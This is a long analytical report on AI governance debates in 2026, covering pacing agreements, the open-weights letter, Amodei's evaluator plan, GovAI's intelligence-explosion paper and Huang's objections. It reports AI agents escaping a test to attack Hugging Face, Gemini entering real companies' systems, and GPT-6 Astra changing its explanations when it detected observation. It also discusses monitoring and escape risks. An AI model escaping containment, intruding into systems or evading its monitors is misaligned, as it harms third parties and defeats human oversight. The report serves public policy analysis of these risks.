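If Lab B paces, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better for Lab A in both cases, and the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both paced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in July to describe the labs' position.

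Suppose the labs agree to pace, and an inspector catches a lab that races with probability *p* and imposes a penalty worth *F* points. If the other lab paces, a lab can expect 4 − *pF* points from cheating and 3 from keeping to the agreement, so it gains nothing by cheating if *pF* is at least 1. The inspector has to catch at least half of all cheating if the penalty is 2 points, but only one case in ten if it is 10 points. A penalty of half a point would not be enough even if the inspector caught every cheat.

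The agreement also holds under the same condition if one lab suspects the other of cheating. Racing would then be worth 1 − *pF* and pacing would be worth 0, so a lab still gains nothing by racing if *pF* is at least 1.

There may be no one to penalize governments that cheat. The other side could respond by racing too, which would cut the cheater's score from 4 to 1. That amounts to a 3-point penalty, so the chance of detection would have to be at least one in three. But this works only if the other side detects the cheating before the cheater has gained a decisive lead, and it does not help a country whose rival races from the start. Each side has to believe that the other will begin by pacing, and common knowledge would help with that.

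False alarms make the problem harder. If an honest lab is wrongly penalized with probability *q*, its expected payoff falls to 3 − *qF*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* ≥ 1. With a penalty of 2 points and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the inspector would have to catch at least 60% of cheating instead of 50%. If an inspection system punishes honest labs almost as often as cheats, governments cannot make it work simply by raising the penalty.

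The model has two equal players, but there are many labs in several countries, and some are ahead of others. Two American labs that paced while a close Chinese competitor raced could both end up with something like the 0 in the table. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that an agreement among American labs could be straightforward and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat.

The scores also depend on what people believe about AI. Gao would presumably give racing alone much less than 4, because he thinks the winner could destroy itself along with everyone else. If racing alone were worth less than 3, a lab would want to pace whenever it expected the other to do so, and the labs would need trust more than penalties to keep the agreement. A lab that considered the danger small might prefer the race to a joint slowdown, and would face no dilemma. The table also has no score for the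 public, who could suffer from an accident at either lab without having any say in the decision.

### Nvidia's letter on open models

Accounts differ about who led the other letter. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft, while Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) calls it Jensen Huang's letter. Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared it in his first post on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The letter's first 25 signatories included Meta, IBM, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

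More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Amazon, SpaceX and two of Nvidia's rivals in AI chips, AMD and Intel. Both companies that Axios named as victims of OpenAI's agents also signed, but Anthropic did not.

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies compare open models to the open-source software that now supports most of the internet. They say anyone can inspect an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards for it. They also argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

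The Hugging Face breach gives some support to this warning, because the models involved were closed, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out. But it also shows an advantage of closed models. Afterward, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that took part and restricted researchers' access to it. If that model's weights had been on the internet, the company could have disabled only its own copy.

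The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. Developers can publish a correction for a flaw in a program, and users have every reason to install it. But if the problem is that a model can help people carry out cyberattacks, an attacker has no reason to install the correction and can keep using the old version. The companies admit part of this, writing that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders would be worse off without open models.

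Their economic argument is more convincing. A company that can download a model does not have to train its own or pay a frontier lab for each use. It can keep its data on its own computers, adapt the model to its work and move to another cloud provider if prices rise. Chipmakers and application developers would also face more competition. Amodei, the most prominent critic of the letter, agreed that open models widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses.

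Nvidia has a commercial reason to make this argument. Organisations that run their own models must buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, and many competing model developers would make Nvidia less dependent on a few large customers. The companies also ask the government to expand startups' and researchers' access to compute, which would probably increase chip sales. AMD and Intel would benefit too. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own servers would still benefit, whatever Nvidia's motives.

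The companies also defend distillation as a common way to improve and test models. They want policymakers to distinguish it from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models, and to address those attempts through specific laws and contracts instead of sweeping restrictions on the technique. They do not say where the line is, leaving it unclear whether a developer could legitimately send millions of questions to a closed model and train on the answers. This matters a great deal to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models other companies want to copy.

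They mainly ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" that would weaken competition or drive innovation abroad. They want protections to respond to "real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers not to assume that closed systems are safer. They also ask for public investment in datasets, software tools and ways to evaluate models. They do not say what evidence would make a restriction no longer premature.

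Nvidia opposed restrictions but supported technical safeguards. On 27 July it announced a coalition with Adobe, the security company CrowdStrike and others to develop AI safety and cybersecurity tools, according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Such tools could help companies protect themselves without giving anyone outside the developer the power to stop a release.

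### Why open weights complicate pacing

A limit on training could cover open and closed models equally. Training a frontier model takes a large number of chips whether or not the developer plans to publish the weights, so inspectors could look for the same signs. If a government found after release that a closed model could automate AI research, it could order the developer to restrict it. But if the model was open, thousands of people could already have copies, and some could be using it to develop better models. Governments would have to agree to stop such a release in advance, or accept that they could not control how people used the model afterwards.

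How much time a slowdown would gain also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Amodei wrote in his reply to the letter, which Anthropic published on 27 July, that distillation can bring the best Chinese models to within "a few months" of the best American ones. He gave no measurement, and his company has an interest in drawing attention to distillation. But the performance of Kimi K3 also suggests that the gap was short.

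An agreement to slow development that covered only closed labs could move the frontier to developers outside it. If open models were six months behind and the closed labs slowed to half their usual speed, open developers continuing at full speed would catch up after a year, because the closed labs would make only six months' worth of progress in that time. Open developers might also slow down, however, if they relied on distillation and had fewer new closed models to learn from. Amodei thinks distillation alone cannot produce a model equal to the American ones.

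A gap of six months can also help defenders. If a closed lab finds that its new model can detect vulnerabilities in common software, it can give the model to the software's developers first, and they have about six months to fix the flaws before an open model can find them too. Releasing the closed model as soon as it is ready, or publishing its weights, would shorten this period, while pacing both closed and open models would lengthen it.

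### Objections to both letters

The AI Daily Brief reports that critics accused the employees of regulatory capture, virtue signalling and naivety about China, and asked why the labs did not simply stop themselves. Regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competition, is the hardest charge to answer. The largest labs offered to help design the tools, and they could afford testing and reporting requirements that might ruin a small competitor. One signatory, Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, called his own support "a bit conflicted" because he firmly opposed regulatory capture.

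The employees can reply that the effect depends on the policy. A costly licence would keep small companies out, but a cap on the most advanced models would mainly hold back the leaders and let others catch up. Song wanted any system to be based on measurable risks and to avoid arbitrary thresholds that stifle innovation. These points address the claim that pacing must favour the largest labs, but not the worry that those labs will choose the version that suits them. Governments would need independent experts to design the rules, and should involve smaller developers.

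The charge of naivety about China is weaker against this request because the signatories want tools that would let each country check what the other was doing. They are not asking the United States to slow down and hope that China follows. Without such tools, neither government could safely find out whether the other was willing to cooperate. Dylan Moore of OpenAI, who signed, insisted that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors continued.

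Amodei made the most serious objection to Nvidia's letter. He thinks wide access to powerful models is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, waiting for demonstrated harm would be a mistake, because nobody can withdraw an open model after the first attack.

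Supporters of the letter can reply that restricting a kind of model removes it only from people who obey the rules. An American company that lost access to Kimi K3 would have one fewer tool for defending itself, while a criminal could still download the model. The Next Web notes that Anthropic made much the same argument in June, when it objected to the government's order against its own models by saying that other companies' models had the same capability.

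This is a good argument against a national ban, and Amodei accepts it. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect his company from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Requiring these tests would not mean assuming that open models are dangerous, which meets one of the companies' demands. But testers would find only what they knew to look for. Amodei also concedes that the tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

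### Where the two requests conflict

In July 2026, Washington could have granted both requests by funding research on verification and opening talks with other governments while leaving existing open models alone. Both groups also wanted better ways to measure what models can do. OpenAI could therefore sign one letter and endorse the other without contradicting itself, at least while pacing was still only something to prepare for.

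The two groups disagree about when governments should act. The employees want tools in place before AI systems can automate research, since progress might then be too fast for new institutions. The companies want protections tied to demonstrated harms. Governments could compromise on a closed model by allowing its release and restricting it if problems appeared, but they have to decide whether to restrict an open-weight model before its release.

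The number of developers is another source of tension. The companies ask policymakers to keep "the frontier plural", with many organisations able to build advanced models. This would spread the benefits of AI and prevent a few labs from controlling it, an outcome Drago also wants to avoid. But every additional frontier developer would also have to join an agreement, accept inspections and trust the others to comply.

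A compute limit would reduce this tension if most developers stayed well below it. Hundreds of companies could adapt and sell smaller open models, and inspectors would need to monitor only the few that trained the largest ones. The arrangement would be harder to maintain when an open-weight developer wanted to release a model that could do AI research with little human help. The employees' reasoning implies that the developer should hold the model back until other safeguards are ready, while the companies would have to decide whether they still considered a restriction premature.

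## September 2026: the labs' and scientists' plans for slower development

In July, employees of the frontier labs had asked for tools that would let everyone slow down later, but in September some of the labs' leaders said that development should already be slower. Early that month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety standards. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out a three-step plan.

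He had two reasons. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

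Amodei wants labs to take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and he wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His proposal does not specify how fast development should go. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause" as a goal.

### Embedded evaluators

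Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, and Amodei names METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, as a possible team. The evaluators would check whether the lab kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess models' alignment during and after training. Tests before release would not be enough. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies considering such arrangements, reports that about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran a research model that OpenAI had not released.

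Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs. A lab can do this under existing law because it needs no agreement with competitors. Forcing an unwilling lab to do the same would require legislation, which Amodei also wants. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him as writing that regulation of all US frontier companies would be the most effective method of pacing.

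Amodei compares the evaluators with bank supervisors. US regulators station staff inside the largest banks, where they can see internal data and question employees. They may notice a growing problem that an annual audit could miss. But a bank supervisor works for an agency with legal powers over the bank, while METR could only report what it found. Even with legal powers, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors found serious weaknesses but failed to make the bank fix them before it collapsed in 2023.

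Financial ties to the labs could also make evaluators less independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic has hired Accenture, a consulting company, as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A company that earns $200 million a year from a lab has a reason not to upset it. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine, which is hostile to Dario Amodei's plan, says that some of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that charity, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario's sister. None of this shows that METR would be lenient towards Anthropic. METR's best-known investigation, of the Hugging Face attack, concerned a rival. Governments could avoid the problem by charging every lab a fee and choosing the evaluators themselves, but they would still have to find enough qualified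 people.

### Agreements between labs, and antitrust law

Embedded evaluators would not slow AI development by themselves. To slow it, Amodei wants frontier labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress".

Holland & Knight describe one possible form of such a limit. If a model could exploit software vulnerabilities by itself at a certain success rate, the lab would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before developing it further or deploying it. The labs could also limit the compute they use for training, restrict how they structure training runs, or limit their use of AI to improve AI.

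Better algorithms would make a compute limit less effective, and models might recognise a capability test. A limit on automated research would address Amodei's main worry directly, but someone would have to decide which work counts as automated research. Amodei concedes that labs might find ways around limits on inputs, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

US labs also face a legal obstacle in the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements without examining their effects, such as price fixing and agreements between competitors simply to restrict output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a pacing agreement could look like an agreement simply to restrict output.

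If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all promised to wait six months before training more capable models, their customers would get better models later than if the companies had competed. None of the three would risk losing customers to the others by waiting. Antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of arrangement, and good intentions may not make it legal. In a 1978 case that Holland & Knight cite, a society of engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price and argued that the ban protected public safety. The Supreme Court rejected that defence.

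The labs would face less antitrust risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable. A federal law on joint research gives such projects some protection, but this cooperation would not limit how fast any lab develops AI. Amodei therefore asks for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says the waiver would let competing labs discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

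The request drew immediate suspicion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse, and Huang raised the issue of antitrust in his reply. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should regulate itself. The labs' leaders could use private talks about safety to discuss prices or keep out newcomers. An antitrust waiver that covered only named safety limits, expired after a fixed time and required officials to attend the talks would make this harder. A law that set the limits itself would be better, because the companies would not need an agreement with their competitors.

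### Agreement with China

To coordinate globally, the United States and other democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One level is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

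The newspaper objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, as satellites could count missile launchers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not cover underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The newspaper exaggerates a little when it says that a data centre training a successor model looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. Kimpson and colleagues found that large training runs had a recognisable rhythm in simulated power data. But a lot of AI research consists of running existing models and small experiments, which inspectors would find much harder to tell from ordinary use. A speed limit would probably have to rely on inspectors inside the labs, and both governments would have to accept them.

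Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead over China through chip controls, action against distillation and better security. The New Indian Express tests this with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Like the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the model compares what each side gains by pausing and by racing, but it lets one side start ahead. It also varies the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is anything to win.

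In one of the model's results, the leader pauses and the other side races to overtake it. The newspaper thinks Amodei assumes this situation in his plan and tries to solve it by cutting off the other side's chips. In the model, the situation ends when the trailing side becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence with Beijing from incidents such as the Hugging Face attack would do more for an agreement than chip controls, but the essay apparently has only one sentence about it. Chip controls could still gain time if China refused to negotiate.

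### What the other companies promised

Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei about pacing and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators with employee-level access. Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but it reports a commitment on evaluators only from OpenAI. Microsoft's clearest connection to these proposals was its scientist Eric Horvitz, who co-wrote, in a personal capacity, the GovAI paper discussed below.

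Reuters reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national AI safety rules on 9 September, three days before the essay. This was consistent with its opposition to SB 1047 in 2024, when Kwon argued that the federal government, not California, should regulate frontier AI. National rules would also bind OpenAI's competitors. By contrast, Altman's promise about evaluators was voluntary, as was the White House accord that OpenAI and five other companies signed later that month.

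None of the companies named a model it would delay. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* criticizes the companies for not saying whether slowing down meant an extra week of tests or six months between generations. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that month, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, shortly before their leaders called for restraint.

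Anthropic had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by 28 September. Each company acted on its own, in response to safety problems, and could resume when it chose.

### The GovAI paper

On 28 September more than 20 researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* through GovAI and a research programme at the University of Cambridge. They included Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Horvitz, Dawn Song of Meta and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Stan reports that they wrote in a personal capacity. They want governments to find out how far AI research is automated, develop ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare for its effects, because there might be no time to do so once one began. They do not ask for an immediate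 slowdown.

GovAI's researchers describe recursive self-improvement as a feedback loop in which AI researchers become more numerous and faster with each improvement they make. OpenAI alone can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. In one test, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, compared with the thousands of people frontier companies employ. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that an expert-level AI system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

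Whether progress then accelerates depends on a number called *r*, the returns to research effort. In the researchers' model, once AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software, *A*. More labour produces more improvements (measured by λ), but improvements get harder to find as *A* rises (measured by β). The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A* raised to the power λ − β, and *r* is λ divided by β. Each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before if *r* is above 1, and more time if *r* is below 1.

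GovAI's researchers take their values from Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r*, based on historical data, fall between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling takes 76% as long as the previous one. If the first took 4.5 months, which is a recent estimate of the current pace, the ninth would take about two weeks. Progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half. With λ = 0.8, β = 1 and the same first doubling time, the ninth would take more than 13 months.

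The estimates are uncertain enough to allow either outcome. In two of the three areas, the 90% range includes values well below 1. The data also come from years when compute was growing quickly, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. That would make the estimates too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make them too low. Researchers have tested such equations only in fields that grew by a few per cent a year.

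Other obstacles could slow the loop even if *r* is above 1. Training runs can take three months or longer, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. After 2028 there will be too little internet text to support even the current rate of progress, though AI systems can practise mathematics and coding on problems whose answers a computer can check. The largest unknown is how much compute experiments will need. If they have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion, but it might if small experiments are enough. Both possibilities have some support from Scher's evidence, described earlier, that many ideas start in small experiments but prove their value only at scale.

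GovAI's researchers describe three risks:

- Capabilities could grow faster than society can adapt, especially where defences depend on slow physical work, as vaccines do.
- Humans could lose control. People who no longer take part in the research may lose the skills to check it, and a misaligned system could corrupt the models it helps to build.
- Power could become concentrated. A government or company with a small lead might turn it into a decisive one, and a rival that feared this might attack first.

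They admit that all three might be milder. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it did in other fields, which would give people more time, and AI systems could also speed up safety research.

The labs hold much of the evidence that could settle these questions, so the researchers propose that companies report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. To estimate whether an explosion is likely, officials would need to know how a lab divides its research spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. To detect the start of one, they would track the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. To judge the risk of losing control, they would ask how a lab supervises its internal AI systems, who approves their wider use, whether they influence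 important research decisions, and what incidents have occurred. Existing laws such as SB 53 either do not adequately cover research inside the labs or do not specify indicators to report.

A company could report its own indicators in a flattering way, which is one reason the researchers also suggest embedded auditors. They cite the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, as models. Both are public bodies with legal powers over the companies they supervise.

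To constrain an explosion, governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, or set what GovAI calls a speed limit, a cap on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. They could require labs to run automated research on isolated networks, so that AI systems could not escape or leak weights. They could also prepare to pause particular research jobs in a data centre without switching off everything else. Between countries, the researchers suggest sharing information about incidents, developing verification tools before anyone needs them, and rehearsing a crisis in war games. They acknowledge that governments could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except one they favour.

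### Has automation made AI progress faster?

There is good evidence that AI systems do much more of the research than they did a year ago. Amodei's claim that progress has become drastically faster as a result is less certain.

Anthropic reports, in figures that GovAI cites, that AI systems completed 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads". The company measured its own work and used its own models to rate it, and those models may have given AI too much or too little credit. Anthropic also reports that AI's share of its code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80%. That share is simpler to count, but it does not show how useful the code was.

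Neither figure measures the speed of progress. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI does 26 days' worth of it instantly while people do the rest as before. The project now takes 74 days, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work. The example is too simple, since AI also helps with the other 74% and lets a lab try more ideas. But it explains how Claude could lead a quarter of the research while Anthropic says it found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI.

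Evidence from outside the labs is mixed. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can usually complete, based on how long the tasks take people. That length doubled about every seven months until 2024 and has doubled about every three months since. If the trend continued, AI could complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. But the trend became steeper in 2024, so it cannot show that anything changed in the summer of 2026. GovAI also notes that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete, and that AI systems that succeed on tests do not always make people more productive.

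In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine the feedback loops through which AI contributes to its own improvement. Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are at universities. They multiply the strengths of the links in each loop, such as how much improvements in AI improve research and how much improvements in research improve AI. If, for example, a 10% improvement in AI leads to another 5% after passing through the whole loop, the next round adds 2.5%, then 1.25%, and the process fades. If the 10% led to another 12%, the process would keep growing without more people or chips.

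In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. GovAI's researchers accept that the threshold has not been reached but think newer systems are probably approaching it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident. In November it predicted an intelligence explosion in 2027 in the title of an update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites.

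Amodei may have seen internal results that justify his stronger claim, but outsiders cannot check them. His case for preparation does not depend on that claim, because if the loops are getting stronger, governments have reason to build inspection systems before the acceleration starts. His case for slowing down immediately depends more on how dangerous current models are, and the Hugging Face attack is better evidence of that than the 26% figure.

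### What an extra year or two would buy

Amodei believes that delaying critical capabilities by a year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if labs used the time to advance alignment. The slowdown required would depend on how close those capabilities are. If a dangerous capability is 12 months away at full speed, labs would have to work at half speed to delay it by one year, and at a third of full speed to delay it by two. If it is six months away, they would have to slow to a third or a fifth of full speed. These are drastic cuts for a plan that does not halt training. If critical capabilities are three years away, labs could gain an extra year by working at three-quarters of full speed.

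Researchers could use the time to study models that already misbehave. METR's independent investigation of the July Hugging Face attack appeared on 26 August. If labs had to investigate each such incident and test a remedy before training a more capable model, a few weeks' delay could prevent the same fault from reappearing in that model. GovAI also identifies harder problems. Nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably to supervise other AI systems, and recent models have become harder to oversee. Each new generation can make earlier work on supervision out of date, so longer gaps between generations would help. Governments could use the time to stockpile medical countermeasures and set up the inspections that the pause letter's signatories wanted in 2023.

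Embedded evaluators could report how much compute and how many staff each lab devoted to safety, to discourage labs from spending the time gained by slower development on products. Amodei's plan would be stronger if it made a minimum share for safety a condition of the agreement.

Some critics think Amodei is still too optimistic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply to Amodei's follow-up, thezvi objects that Amodei assumes good practice and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If alignment instead requires a scientific breakthrough, two extra years might pass without one, and labs would need a way to stop, not just to slow down.

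Others object that slower development would delay medical cures. The *ModelTalk* panel discussed what an 18-month pause would mean for cancer cures, and Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would have prevented half of those deaths, delaying its cures by a year would lead to 30 million deaths, or about 0.4% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks that chance is 0.1% should therefore reject the delay, but someone who thinks it is 10% should accept it if they believe a year of safety work would remove more than a twenty-fifth of the danger. Labs might also be able to slow automated AI research while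 medical AI continued at full speed, which would reduce the number of deaths from delay.

The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer new models and proven methods to copy, so they would probably slow down too.

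Limits on compute would also set American labs back less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. If a step took three times as much, a lab that gave up half its compute would fall back about 0.6 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute or automated research would use up some, but probably not all, of the American lead. This weakens the case for waiting until China agrees, at least for a moderate slowdown, but it does not show that the United States could safely work at a fifth of its current speed for years.

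Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) proposes a compromise in which labs keep developing models at full speed but test them longer before release, as drug companies do with new medicines. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead, because Chinese labs would have to wait longer for new models to copy. Longer testing would protect the public from some misuse. But an unreleased AI model, unlike an untested medicine, can help to develop the next one, and OpenAI's unreleased model had already attacked another company.

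## September and October 2026: the suppliers' case against new rules

Within days of Amodei's essay, Jensen Huang rejected both new laws and a deliberate slowdown. "The market forces are already there, we don't need any new laws," he said at Dreamforce, a technology conference in San Francisco (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations*). Soon afterwards, CBS News asked him whether AI progress should slow down, and he said, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else" (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). On 23 September, the New York Times released a long interview in which the podcast host Ezra Klein pressed him on what these short answers left out.

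Huang gave these interviews as Nvidia's chief executive. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) reported that he resigned on 12 November, and Nolan's *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the board reinstated him on 23 November.

Together, his answers make one argument. AI safety is an engineering problem, and a lab that has not solved it should not release its product. Customers and courts will punish a lab that releases it anyway, so governments need no new laws. Testing is part of building good technology, so a careful lab can still move fast. A lab that wants to stop can do so alone, without an antitrust waiver.

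### Safety as an engineering problem

Huang describes an AI agent as software that has an objective and plans how to reach it. In *黄仁勋最新访谈*, the Chinese writer 冷眸 (2026) reports that Huang sees nothing mysterious about groups of cooperating agents, because computers have run cooperating processes for decades and programmers have long talked of "spawning" and "killing" them. Huang also objects to calling agents relentless, arguing that software has no will.

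*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang told Klein the attack on Hugging Face had exposed two engineering faults. One was poor containment, because OpenAI had not properly isolated its agents. The other was poor alignment. Huang described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

A similar incident at Google supports his argument about containment. During a cybersecurity test, Google's Gemini model unexpectedly gained internet access and entered the systems of three real companies. According to Free Press Journal, Google said the model stopped each time it recognised that a system was real. Better isolation would have prevented all three intrusions, regardless of the model's objective.

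Alignment is harder to treat this way. Engineers verify a chip by comparing its behaviour with a detailed specification, but nobody has a complete list of what an AI agent must not do. A chip also does not behave differently because someone is testing it. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra produced misaligned outcomes 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, and that the model sometimes detected that it was being observed and changed its explanations. OpenAI says Astra still has difficulty hiding its reasoning during complex tasks. Even so, a good test score is weaker evidence of safety if the model can detect that it is being tested.

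Huang could reply that engineers often build things that no one fully understands. He pointed out to Klein that nobody knows every transistor in a modern computer, so engineers have to study how the larger parts work together. If models can recognise tests, labs need to design better ones, which is also engineering work.

Huang may be right that AI safety is an engineering problem, but it does not follow that governments need no new laws, because that leaves open who should check the engineers' work. Aircraft safety is also an engineering problem, and the Federal Aviation Administration still certifies aircraft.

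Huang treats recursive self-improvement the same way. Software has long helped engineers design computers, which then run better software, so he sees the process as ordinary computer engineering. He accepts that the loop is getting faster. But human engineers have always done much of the work in that loop, and their number and speed limited it. The history of chip design cannot show what would happen if AI systems replaced most of them. Huang answers that no company could let its software change at any moment, so each new version would have to go through a release process. This would protect customers, but a lab could go through many versions internally before releasing one.

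Huang is much more dismissive of forecasts of catastrophe. In July he called the idea that AI would end humanity "complete nonsense" (Axios, *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*, 2026). When Klein mentioned Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI destroys society, Huang called the estimate irresponsible and said it had no basis in research. He pointed out that Hinton had once advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them.

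Hinton's 10% and a figure close to zero are both judgements rather than measurements, and calling the danger nonsense requires at least as much evidence as putting it at 10%. Hinton's mistake about radiologists is a reason to be cautious about his timing, but it is very little evidence about whether a lab could lose control of its agents.

### Harm before a product is released

When Klein asked what a lab should do if it could not make its AI safe, Huang said, "Don't ship the product." Klein reminded him that OpenAI had not shipped the agents that attacked Hugging Face; they had escaped from a test.

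Huang answered that a lab should find the cause of such a failure, fix it and improve its procedures. If a lab said it could not contain its experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", because the damage to humanity would be too great (TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026)). He promised to close Nvidia if it lost control of its own technology.

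This is stricter than Amodei's plan, which would slow training without halting it. The two men differ more over who should judge whether a lab is in control. Amodei wants outsiders inside the lab, while Huang mostly relies on the lab to admit that it has a problem. At Dreamforce he told companies to pause "if at any time you feel it's not in control". In July OpenAI did not recognize that it had lost control until it was too late. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test.

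Most labs will also fall somewhere between full control and none. Suppose a lab runs 5,000 tests a year and its containment works in 99.9% of them. It should expect about five escapes a year, yet its managers could honestly say they know how to contain their experiments. Five escapes might be tolerable if each one wasted someone's afternoon, but not if one could disable a hospital. Huang's rule needs a limit on acceptable risk and someone other than the lab to apply it.

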